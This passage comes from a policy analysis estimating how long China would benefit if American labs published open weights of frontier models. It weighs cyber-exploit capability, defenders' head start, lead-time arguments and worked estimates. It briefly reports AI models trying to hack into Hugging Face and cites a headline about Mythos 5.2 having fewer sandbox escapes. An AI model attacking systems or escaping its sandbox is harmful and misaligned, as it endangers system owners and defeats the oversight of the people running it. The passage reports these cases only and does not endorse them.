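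The 54.4% is the developer's own figure, but competitors and outside testers also found the model strong. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as close in this skill. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

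In July, one Chinese lab was already close to having a model that could build complete exploits. An assessor who had looked only at Kimi K3, from another Chinese lab, would have concluded that China had no such model, and might have expected that to last for months.

### The defenders' window

While only defenders can use the best closed models, they have time to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have equally good tools. Publishing the weights of such a model ends this head start at once.

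Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for this reason. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, and started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). In AISI's tests that month, the model was the first to complete The Last Ones. A newer version completed it in six of ten attempts, according to a May report (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

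Fasano and colleagues report that the project's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos, which suggests that defenders used the time. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, however. For a single flaw,

exposure = max(0, date users install the fix − date attackers can exploit the flaw)

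Suppose that defenders get a new model on 1 April. They find a flaw by 1 June, publish the fix on 1 July, and users have installed it by 1 October. If attackers get an equal model on 1 September and also need two months to find the flaw, they find it on 1 November, too late to use it. If the developer had published the weights on 1 April, the attackers could have found the flaw on 1 June and used it for four months. (All these dates are invented.)

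The head start may be less effective than this, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In the same example, attackers who get the model on 1 September could learn about the flaw from the fix and have a month to use it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of this with GLM-5.3 on six releases of Firefox. The model produced a working exploit for each release before users would have received the relevant fix, for about $1,000 in computing per release. Preparation and early testing had cost over $100,000, and similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. The paper recommends shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

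### If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview

If Anthropic had released the weights on 7 April, China would have had a model of this kind that day. Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model 129 days later, so the release would have given China the capability a little over four months early. The true gap could be shorter, because Z.ai had the model before announcing it, or longer, if GLM-5.3 was not quite as good as Anthropic's model.

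Some Chinese organisations had access to GLM-5.3 before the public did. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai worked with two universities and several Chinese security companies, and that in trials they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. A government could have asked for similar access.

People disagree about how much harm an April release would have done. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes his own earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the first month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October he still largely stood by his argument but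 said he was nervous about it. He also pointed out that an attacker needs more than an exploit to do harm.

The quiet month is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released in April. By the time GLM-5.3 became available, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to fix flaws for more than four months. An April release would have given attackers the model before that work was done. Successful espionage would also produce a quiet month, because intelligence services try not to disrupt the networks they enter. Black October doesn't settle the question either, because both defenders and attackers were using the new models to find flaws.

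### What a state with good hackers would gain

China already has skilled hackers, and states keep software flaws secret for their own use. Saxe's *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) argues that a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the flaws that AI models find without using those models.

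If Saxe is right, a release would let the same Chinese hackers attack many more networks at once, but would not get them into any network that China could not already enter. Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro broke through one of AISI's new cyber ranges in three of ten attempts, and that a successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost as much, each success costs about $140 in computing, far less than a human expert's time.

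A shortage of chips would hardly limit this use. AISI allowed up to 200 million tokens per attempt. Running continuously, the 2,500 chips in the earlier example of 100,000 analysts could process about 300 billion new tokens a day, enough for 1,500 attempts at that limit.

China can already get much of this benefit from its own models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in the threat, but if the reports are right, China didn't have to wait for a new American release to run such operations. The release would add only the difference in capability between the two models, which would be large if only the American one could defeat a well-secured network.

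Undisclosed flaws also lose their value when someone else finds and fixes them. A foreign intelligence service may have been saving some of the 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing. A state that loses part of its stock this way has more use for a model that can find replacements, so a release can still have value to a state that already has a stock of flaws.

### Missing defenders and untuned models

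AISI's ranges have no staff watching for intruders, and setting off alarms does not count against a model. Success on a range therefore overstates what a model could do against a well-run company. The effect on the lag is less clear, because the closed models faced the same easy conditions. If the better models are also stealthier, the gap would be wider against active defenders.

The objection only partly applies to the newer ranges. The one that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three times had antivirus software on every machine, but it still had a planted route in, and nobody responded to the attack. A real incident gives a rough idea of what defenders can do. The Decoder reported that in July OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, which fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

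AISI also made no special effort to get the best from the open-weight models, so it says it probably underestimated them slightly. Saxe expects attackers to go further by removing a model's safety training and training it on hacking. A state could do this with a Chinese model today, which would bring that model closer to the American frontier and reduce what the state gains from a release. But the state could do the same with the released model. To measure what the release adds, a tester would have to give both models the same further training and run them against the same defended network.

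## Whether a lead of a few months matters

Suppose an analyst finds that a release would give China a capability four months early. Those months are valuable if China can use them for something that lasts after its own labs catch up, or for something that can't wait until then. That can happen under four conditions:

1. The capability works only until defenders adapt to it, so most of the benefit goes to whoever has it first.
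2. The released model has crossed a threshold that the rival's best model has not, and can do something important that the rival's model can't do at all.
3. The rival's labs use the model to speed up their research, and the gains compound.
4. A crisis or war begins before the rival would have had the capability anyway.

If none of these holds, the release is little more than a convenience. For example, a ministry's translators get slightly better software in March instead of July, and by August it makes no difference. People who argue about lead time seldom say which condition they have in mind, so they can disagree about "a few months" while thinking of different uses.

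### Arguments that a short lead is worth little

Mark Zuckerberg published a letter defending open models on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled, a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies do little to stop theft. His argument implies that withholding a model produces no lead, which is true only if theft is close to certain. At the 5% chance used in the earlier worked example, theft shortens a lead of four and a half months by about a week on average.

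Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024), published the same day, quotes an interview in which Zuckerberg called it unrealistic to think that the United States would ever be years ahead of China in AI, but added that even a lead of several months can "compound" into a clear advantage. He therefore accepts that months matter, but thinks the United States gains more from openness than it gives away, because the country "thrives on open and decentralized innovation". Nobody has measured that trade-off. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune, he wrote that American open models should aim "to be the best globally". Such a model would be ahead of every Chinese open model, and perhaps of China's closed ones too, so it could give Chinese labs much more than Amazon's Ergo does.

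Other writers think that denying technology to a rival helps it catch up sooner. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. They suggest the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build cheaper technology of its own. They also report that Chinese open-weight models handled under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and about 61% of traffic among its top models in 2026.

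The evidence on chip export controls is mixed. Recorded Future, in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), judges that the controls "almost certainly" led Beijing to speed up its funding for chips and computing. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, replies that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority and spent heavily on it before the controls. DeepSeek's founder, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, said that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on chip shipments. A ban can make a rival try harder and still leave it short of chips for years. OpenRouter's figures don't settle the question, because customers may choose a Chinese model for its price.

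The argument that withholding a technology pushes a rival to develop its own is weaker for model weights than for chips. When Chinese companies can no longer import Nvidia's chips, they order from Huawei instead, and Huawei can use the money to improve its chips. But Chinese labs already compete with each other and publish their own models, so withholding one American model gives them little extra reason to build better ones.

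Graylin and Rosenwasser see Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as a reaction to the denial of access to American models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first American export control on an AI model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as AI without borders. The Commerce Department later reversed its ban on Fable 5. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order could have affected only when Z.ai released the model and how it advertised it.

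Graylin and Rosenwasser criticize denial, but they accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile actor "real advantages" if its safeguards failed. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so this concern applies to an open release of such a model. The 2026 Just Security essay *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* opposes restrictions on American open weights but concedes that export controls may buy time, which leaves open how much that time is worth.

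One common answer is that armed forces and companies absorb new technology too slowly for a few months to matter. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the spread of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. Recorded Future expects the spread of AI, more than innovation, to decide which country benefits most.

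### Slow forces and fast ones

Slow adoption seems to make a four-month lead worthless to an armed force that needs 18 months to field a new tool. Whether it really does depends on how the force spends the 18 months. Suppose that an American company publishes a model on 1 January 2027 and an equally good Chinese model follows on 1 May. For each user,

time gained = date of first use without the release − date of first use with it

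| User | First use with the release | First use without it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force that starts its 18 months of work when it gets the model | 1 July 2028 | 1 November 2028 | four months |
| Force that starts on 1 January 2027 with an older model and switches before it finishes | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 | none |
| Hacking unit that needs a week | 8 January 2027 | 8 May 2027 | four months |

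If adopting a model takes 18 months, a four-month lead disappears only for a force that can start the work before it has the new model. Most forces probably can, because much of the work, such as buying servers, connecting databases and training staff, is the same for any model. A force that waits for the model keeps its four-month lead but gets it 18 months late, when newer models will probably have overtaken both the released model and the state's own equivalent. It would benefit only if a war fell between July and November 2028, or if it could not install a newer model.

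The four-month lead is worth far more to the hacking unit than to either force. The unit can immediately use the model to break into networks before their owners adapt, and it may keep that access after May. If the released model can also defeat defences that no Chinese model can, the unit can reach targets in January that it could not otherwise have reached until May.

A delay shortens the lead if it applies only to the released model. The intelligence agency in the earlier example lost three of its four months to security checks. If it had to check the Chinese model for three months too, the checks would postpone the gain but not reduce it.

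The 18 months is an assumption, since no public figures show how long the PLA takes to field a language model. Small projects may take less time. Probasco and colleagues found that many of the PLA's AI requests set deadlines of three to six months, though those contracts were mostly for trials. Adoption also gets faster once the first system is in place. A unit that already runs DeepSeek on its own network has the servers, data connections and trained staff, so it might replace the model in weeks. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect little from a unit's first chatbot, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the models it installs later.

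### Arguments that even a short lead counts

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously aimed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He was speaking about technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, not AI models, three weeks before the first big chip controls.

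The reasoning in Sullivan's speech supports withholding chips better than it supports withholding model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a chip generation lasts two to three years, so a two-generation lead would last four to six years, while Chinese models trail by months. A rival that wants better chips also has to build factories and obtain machines that few companies can make. Publishing weights does, however, undercut the chip controls.

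Sullivan's emphasis has since shifted. In his 2026 essay, he describes a contest with "no end date", in which discovering something first is not enough if others deploy it faster. He still wants strict controls on advanced chips, so he is now arguing for adoption as well as a lead.

Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to extend export controls to AI systems themselves. His ENFORCE Act would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for exporting certain AI systems and restrict Americans' work with Chinese labs. The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that under existing law, an American company could sell its most powerful model to China without applying for a licence. In remarks published by the committee, McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project and cited a finding that China was using commercial AI to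 prepare its military for a war over Taiwan.

The comparison with the atomic bomb depends on a capability threshold that only one country has crossed. In 1945 only the United States could build the bomb, and the Soviet Union took four years to test its own. The comparison would fit a released model only if that model could do something that no Chinese model could, and even then the lead would probably last months rather than years.

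McCaul's point about Taiwan relies on a war beginning inside the window. If the chance of a war were 5% a year (an invented figure), the chance of one starting in a given four-month period would be about 1.7%. A small probability can still matter when the possible loss is so large, but the PLA would also need to have the released model in service by then, and the model would have to change the outcome of the war. A government planning an attack could time it to fall inside the window. It would be unlikely to do so for a slightly better language model, but it might for a temporary ability to disable an enemy's networks.

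The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 (*Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). AIP's legislative tracker lists no further action (*Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act*), and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

McCaul was inconsistent about whether the bill would cover open weights. In May 2024 he said it would control closed systems without "affecting open-source models". In November, after the news about ChatBIT, he called it necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to the Just Security essay *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. The essay warns that the bill could effectively ban American open-weight releases.

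The bill's wording allows for such a ban. Baker Botts' *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation* quotes an interim definition covering systems that show dangerous capabilities "or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" them. Open-weight models are the easiest to modify, though BIS could have exempted them in its own rules.

ChatBIT was a poor example for McCaul's purpose because it seems to have met none of the four conditions. The chatbot could soon have run on a Chinese model, and no military is known to have used it.

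### Whether advantages compound

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, arguing for chip controls in January 2025, raised the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. 404 Media quotes the passage in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same case at greater length. More computing power lets a lab run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". That is three to six times the four months in the example. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it proposes.

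Suppose that progress compounds, with a lab's rate of progress depending only on how good its models already are. If a release puts the lab half a month ahead of where it would have been, the lab reaches every later milestone half a month early. The lead in time stays the same, but the lead in capability grows if progress speeds up. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, half a month of progress is about 0.6 points. At four times that rate, it is 2.3 points.

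A lab can extend a lead of a few months only by turning it into something that speeds up research, such as revenue to buy more chips. An American lab can do this more easily than a Chinese one, which may be unable to get the chips at any price. A Chinese lab's gain from a release may also fade, because its competitors publish models and methods that would have helped it catch up anyway.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal expects the gap between AI powers and their followers to widen if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. But he treats the United States and China as the two dominant powers, and the countries he thinks might never catch up are middle powers such as India and Japan. Little can therefore be inferred from his argument about a gap of a few months between American and Chinese labs.

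Anthropic also gives a reason to value a lead even if its benefits do not compound. If Chinese labs are close behind, American companies may feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate them. A release would then do harm by leaving American developers less time for caution, even if China gained no military advantage. This harm is hard to estimate, because a company with a longer lead might use the time to build a more powerful model instead.

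### Institutions and the pace of AI's effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a more careful version of the argument about slow adoption. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast it affects society. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as problems for institutions to work on, not as proof that nothing will change. They are not writing about rival states, but an air force also has bottlenecks in testing, training and procurement.

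They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against strong compounding for now, though METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal even if it can't do the research alone.

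The best published counterargument to the adoption argument came from Anthropic, six months before the adoption argument appeared. Anthropic argues that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, a regime can field it "in weeks, not years". It gives no data for this, and the claim is much more plausible for some of these uses than for others.

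A lead of a few months most plausibly matters for exploiting software flaws. Hackers don't need a regulator's approval or their victims' cooperation, and they can tell at once whether an exploit works. Kapoor and colleagues say AI has progressed rapidly on such easily checked tasks, so their argument is compatible with a short lead being dangerous in hacking. Targeting, by contrast, depends on sensors, databases and weapons that take years to build and connect, although a military that already has them could install a better model quickly. Anthropic states that the PLA is procuring DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but the public evidence consists mostly of tenders, research and trials.

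Defenders can also move fast. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If other defenders responded as quickly, an attacker's four-month lead would lose much of its value before it ended. Many will not, since a hospital or a water company has far fewer software engineers than a browser developer. A lead is therefore less valuable when the rival's own army is slow to adopt the model, and more valuable when the rival's targets are slow to respond.

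### Disagreements about facts and about the future

Sullivan and the law student Tal Feldman, in an article reprinted in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), trace many policy disputes to three questions. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans, or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier or planning to follow and imitate? If superintelligence is coming, they write, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive", partly because the leader might use the time to stop others from reaching it. If progress levels off, they put more weight on spreading AI widely.

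Several of the disagreements about lead time are about facts, though governments and companies hide the answers. These include how well American labs protect their weights, how long a particular PLA unit takes to replace a model, and how much chip controls have slowed Chinese progress. Whether China is racing is also partly a factual question, about what Beijing is doing now. Graylin and Rosenwasser infer that China is not in an all-out race because Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200, even though the chip is better than the domestic ones available to them. Anthropic thinks Beijing is determined to lead, and cites the tens of billions of dollars it has put into AI and chips. Both observations are consistent with Beijing wanting frontier AI built on Chinese chips.

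Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match closed models at hacking, but the next breakthrough may be harder or easier to copy.

Other disagreements are about how fast AI will advance, and no present measurement can settle them. Two analysts may agree that a release gives China a model four months before it could train one, and that its labs can use the model immediately. If one expects progress to continue at today's rate and the other expects it to become four times as fast, the second expects those four months to bring as much progress as 16 months do now. The second analyst will also expect models to cross important thresholds more often, so one is more likely to be crossed during those four months. Analysts who include compounding in an estimate should state the rate of progress they assume and give the value of hacking and crisis uses separately, so that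 readers who expect a different rate can revise the compounding part without redoing the rest.

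## Four worked estimates

The same steps give very different answers for different releases. The table below gives results for four cases, and the calculations follow it. Each duration starts on the day the weights become public. Inputs with no published figure are guesses, marked "assumed".

| Case | Advantage in general capability | Input that moves the answer most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B and China, July 2024 | 45 to 186 days, probably about 105 | which tests a Chinese model has to match |
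| Amazon's Ergo and China, December 2026 | none, though perhaps 73 days on some coding work | whether Amazon's private tests resemble the user's work |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and China, if Anthropic published the weights on 6 December 2026 | 37 to 215 days, probably about 93 | the lag for the duration, and the research speed-up for the labs' gain |
| A state without a frontier lab | none from Ergo, 37 to 215 days from Fable 5.2 | whether the best Chinese models stay open |

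### Llama 3.1 405B and China, July 2024

Meta's Llama model was well ahead of DeepSeek-V2, which had come out that May. Before post-training, Llama scored 85.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and DeepSeek-V2 scored 78.5%. These figures come from *Hunyuan-Large* (Sun, Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese company Tencent's technical report on its own model.

China had other routes to Llama's level. OpenAI's GPT-4o had performed at that level since 13 May, so a small team with covert access to it gained nothing from Llama's release. The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 2 the day after Llama, so the advantage from Llama lasted one day for any task that Mistral's model could do equally well. Other users who needed more than Mistral Large 2 offered had to wait for a Chinese lab to match Llama.

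| Chinese model | Weights public | Days after Llama | Where it matched Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | early September 2024 | about 45 | mathematics and coding |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 September 2024 | 58 | some tests, including mathematics |
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | early November 2024 | about 105 | most tests, but not hard science questions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 156 | general knowledge, including a harder test |

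In Tencent's comparison of the finished models, DeepSeek-V2.5 was slightly ahead of Llama on MATH, a set of competition problems (74.7% to 73.8%), level on the coding test HumanEval, and far behind on MMLU (80.4% to 87.3%). Hunyuan-Large beat Llama on all three but trailed it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (42.4% to 51.1%). The Chinese developers chose most of these tests. Small differences also mean little, since DeepSeek reported 88.6% on MMLU for the same Llama model that Tencent put at 87.3%.

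A programmer therefore gained about six weeks from Llama, and a scientist perhaps five months. Tencent's 105 days is a reasonable central estimate for general use.

These dates would be too early if Llama had sped up the Chinese models. Alibaba must have been well into its work on Qwen2.5 by July, since 58 days is barely enough to pretrain, adapt and test a large model. DeepSeek had time to train V3 after Llama came out, but it used a design it had developed for V2. Assuming Llama still saved DeepSeek a month, V3 would otherwise have appeared 186 days after Llama's release.

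Tencent's report has more direct evidence of influence. Sun and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 paper when they explain how they chose their model's size and kept the last stage of training stable. They took these ideas from the paper, which Meta could have published without releasing the weights. They graded training examples with their own 70-billion-parameter model.

Chinese labs could save little computation by building on Llama. By Tencent's own formula, pretraining Hunyuan-Large took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama. That leaves out the computation needed to generate 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic training data. Even so, a lab as efficient as Tencent would have saved only a small part of Meta's computation by starting from Llama, and its model would have used nearly eight times as many parameters per token as Hunyuan-Large. AI did so little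 AI research in 2024 that the gain from using Llama to help with research was close to zero.

Llama also needed more chips to run. With chips as fast as Nvidia's H200, the 100,000 analysts in the earlier example would need about 18,000 for Llama and about 3,300 for Qwen2.5-72B, so Qwen, the Chinese model released two months later, was better for mass use. A small intelligence team could have run Llama on a single server, but assuming security checks took three months, the team would have had only about two weeks to use it before Tencent's model appeared. The gain in hacking ability was probably negligible, since no model completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack until April 2026.

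Chinese agencies may not have had to wait for any of these releases. Tencent says its chatbot began using a trillion-parameter model in February 2024, five months before Llama 3.1 was released. Sun and colleagues don't report how good that model was. If it was as good as Llama and the government could use it, Llama gave the state no advantage.

### Amazon's Ergo and China, December 2026

The release gives the rival state no general advantage, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public. Any gain has to come from particular tasks, such as those in Amazon's private tests.

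Dividing a model's success rate by its cost per task gives the number of tasks it completes per dollar. On AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test, Ergo costs $1.41 a task and Kimi costs $1.58. With the success rates in the table below, Ergo completes about 25% more tasks for the same money. Amazon gives no costs for the two public tests, so we assume the same cost ratio for those rows.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo's completed tasks per dollar, compared with Kimi |
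|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (private) | 65.4% | 58.6% | 25% more |
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2% | 77.9% | 7% more |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2% | 63.3% | 18% fewer |

Whether Ergo is worth having depends on the choice of test. A Chinese company would gain something by switching to Ergo if its work resembles Amazon's, but would lose if its work resembles Terminal-Bench. Ergo also beats Kimi on one public coding test, FrontierSWE v2, but it leads the best Chinese model there, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by only 1.3 points.

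This estimate of how long the narrower advantage lasts assumes that Moonshot's next model beats Ergo on this work and that the gap between K3.1 Pro and the next model is the same as the gap between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 100 days apart, so the next model would arrive on 12 February 2027, 73 days after Ergo. The advantage would be shorter if another Chinese lab released a model that beat Ergo sooner, and zero for anyone who already had such a model in private.

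Ergo should not be very hard to run in China. The two most popular programs for serving open-weight models support it, according to the TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot.

Chinese labs would gain little research help from Ergo. On FrontierML, a public test of machine-learning work, Ergo scores 24.5 and Kimi 29.6. A lab might still train its own model on Ergo's solutions to long tasks, since Ergo did better than Kimi on Amazon's test of such tasks. But a lab with covert access to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored nearly three times as high as Ergo, already has a much better source of solutions.

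Ergo's military uses are limited too. It reads and writes only text, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, so it can't examine satellite images or diagrams. Amazon's launch results include no hacking test. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro already does well at hacking, this estimate assumes zero cyber gain, though an independent test could change that.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and China, if the weights became public

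Anthropic released Fable 5.2 as a closed model on 9 November 2026. Suppose it published the weights on 6 December, 27 days later. If China would have matched the model after a certain lag from 9 November, then

duration of advantage = max(0, lag − 27 days)

| Lag | Basis | Chinese match | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | a claim made after Kimi K3 | 23 November 2026 | none |
| 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 January 2027 | 37 days |
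| 95 days | Kimi K3 | 12 February 2027 | 68 days |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for open-weight models | 9 March 2027 | 93 days |
| 6 months | GLM-5.2 | 9 May 2027 | 154 days |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 July 2027 | 215 days |

The two-week figure is from the headline of flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The article quotes Fedasiuk's view that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. For public models, two weeks is already too short. On 3 December, 24 days after Fable 5.2 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, still below Fable 5.2's 368.

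The eight-month figure probably overstates how far China's best model lags. But CAISI also found that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by about that much, so the figure doesn't just reflect one model's poor result.

The lags of 64 and 95 days are probably too short for a forecast, because Raschka measured them at release, when the lag is shortest. Matching a new American model may take much longer. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, and Moonshot first had an open-weight model above its level on 4 November, 148 days later. If Fable 5.2 took as long to match, the advantage would be 121 days.

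The rate of progress gives a figure in between. From 9 June to 9 November, the best score by a public closed model rose from 323 to 368, or 45 points in 153 days. Assuming Moonshot improved at that rate from 4 November, it would gain the missing 31 points in about 105 days and match Fable 5.2 on 17 February, 73 days after the weights came out. Epoch AI's average gives 93 days, which is the central estimate here because Chinese models are further behind on some indices than on the Progress Index.

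The Chinese state could have a matching model before the public does. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 11 days before its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro 12 days before. If a state agency got the next model's weights at launch, the shortest duration in the table would fall from 37 days to about 25. If we assume it got them a month before publication, the duration would fall to about a week.

The value of those days depends heavily on the task, as Amazon's results for both models show.

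| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 29.6 | 53.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science) | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, long tasks) | 13.1 | 72.6 |

A weapons laboratory that wants a model to work alone on a long scientific problem could gain a great deal from Fable 5.2, while a ministry that writes reports or a company that fixes ordinary software might gain nothing.

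Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Fable 5.2. It charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 8 and 13 times Amazon's prices for Ergo. Prices include profit, so they are a poor guide to computing costs, but this estimate assumes that Fable 5.2 needs ten times as many chips as Ergo. The 100,000 analysts would then need 25,000 chips instead of 2,500, and a million research agents would need a million chips, which a Chinese lab could hardly spare.

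A hacking unit needs far fewer chips, and with 2,500 it could still make about 150 long attempts a day. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the safeguards as the only difference. A unit that had Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos's abilities, which Anthropic withholds from ordinary customers. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

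Open-weight models have recently trailed by four to seven months at hacking, so the cyber advantage would last 93 to 185 days. The gain during that time is roughly

extra intrusions = targets per month × (success rate with the release − success rate without it) × months of advantage

Suppose a unit attacks 20 well-defended networks a month and succeeds against 50% of them with Fable 5.2 but 10% with Kimi (all assumed figures). Fable 5.2 would let it break into 8 more networks a month, or 24 to 49 more over the lag. If human defenders cut the success rates to 10% and 2%, the total would fall to between 5 and 10. Changing the success rates alters the estimate by a factor of five, while the uncertainty in the lag alters it by a factor of two. Better tests against active defenders would therefore improve the estimate more than another measurement of the lag.

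Publication would also shorten the defenders' head start. Organisations with access to Mythos 5.2 would have had 27 days, instead of four to seven months, to find and fix flaws before every attacker got the model.

The computation used to train Fable 5.2 would overstate what Chinese labs would save by getting it, as it did with Llama. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about eleven times its estimate for Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24). K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only slightly lower. A lab might gain more by using Fable 5.2's outputs to train a smaller model that it could afford to run. Assuming that collecting the outputs, training and testing took a month, about two months of the central three-month estimate would remain.

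Research help is the least certain gain. The central estimate starts from the earlier example of a release that made a lab's research 29% faster. Because chips for experiments are limited, overall progress speeds up by only about 8%. The low estimate uses 3%, for a lab whose own models already help a lot. The high estimate uses 80%, which assumes the lab gains the entire speed-up that METR tentatively credits to AI at Anthropic.

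| Estimate | Duration of advantage | Faster progress (assumed) | Research time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37 days | 3% | 1 day |
| Central | 93 days | 8% | 7 days |
| High | 215 days | 80% | 172 days |

Changing only the duration in the central estimate gives a gain of 3 to 17 days, while changing only the speed-up gives 3 to 74 days. The speed-up therefore affects the gain more, and it is also harder to measure.

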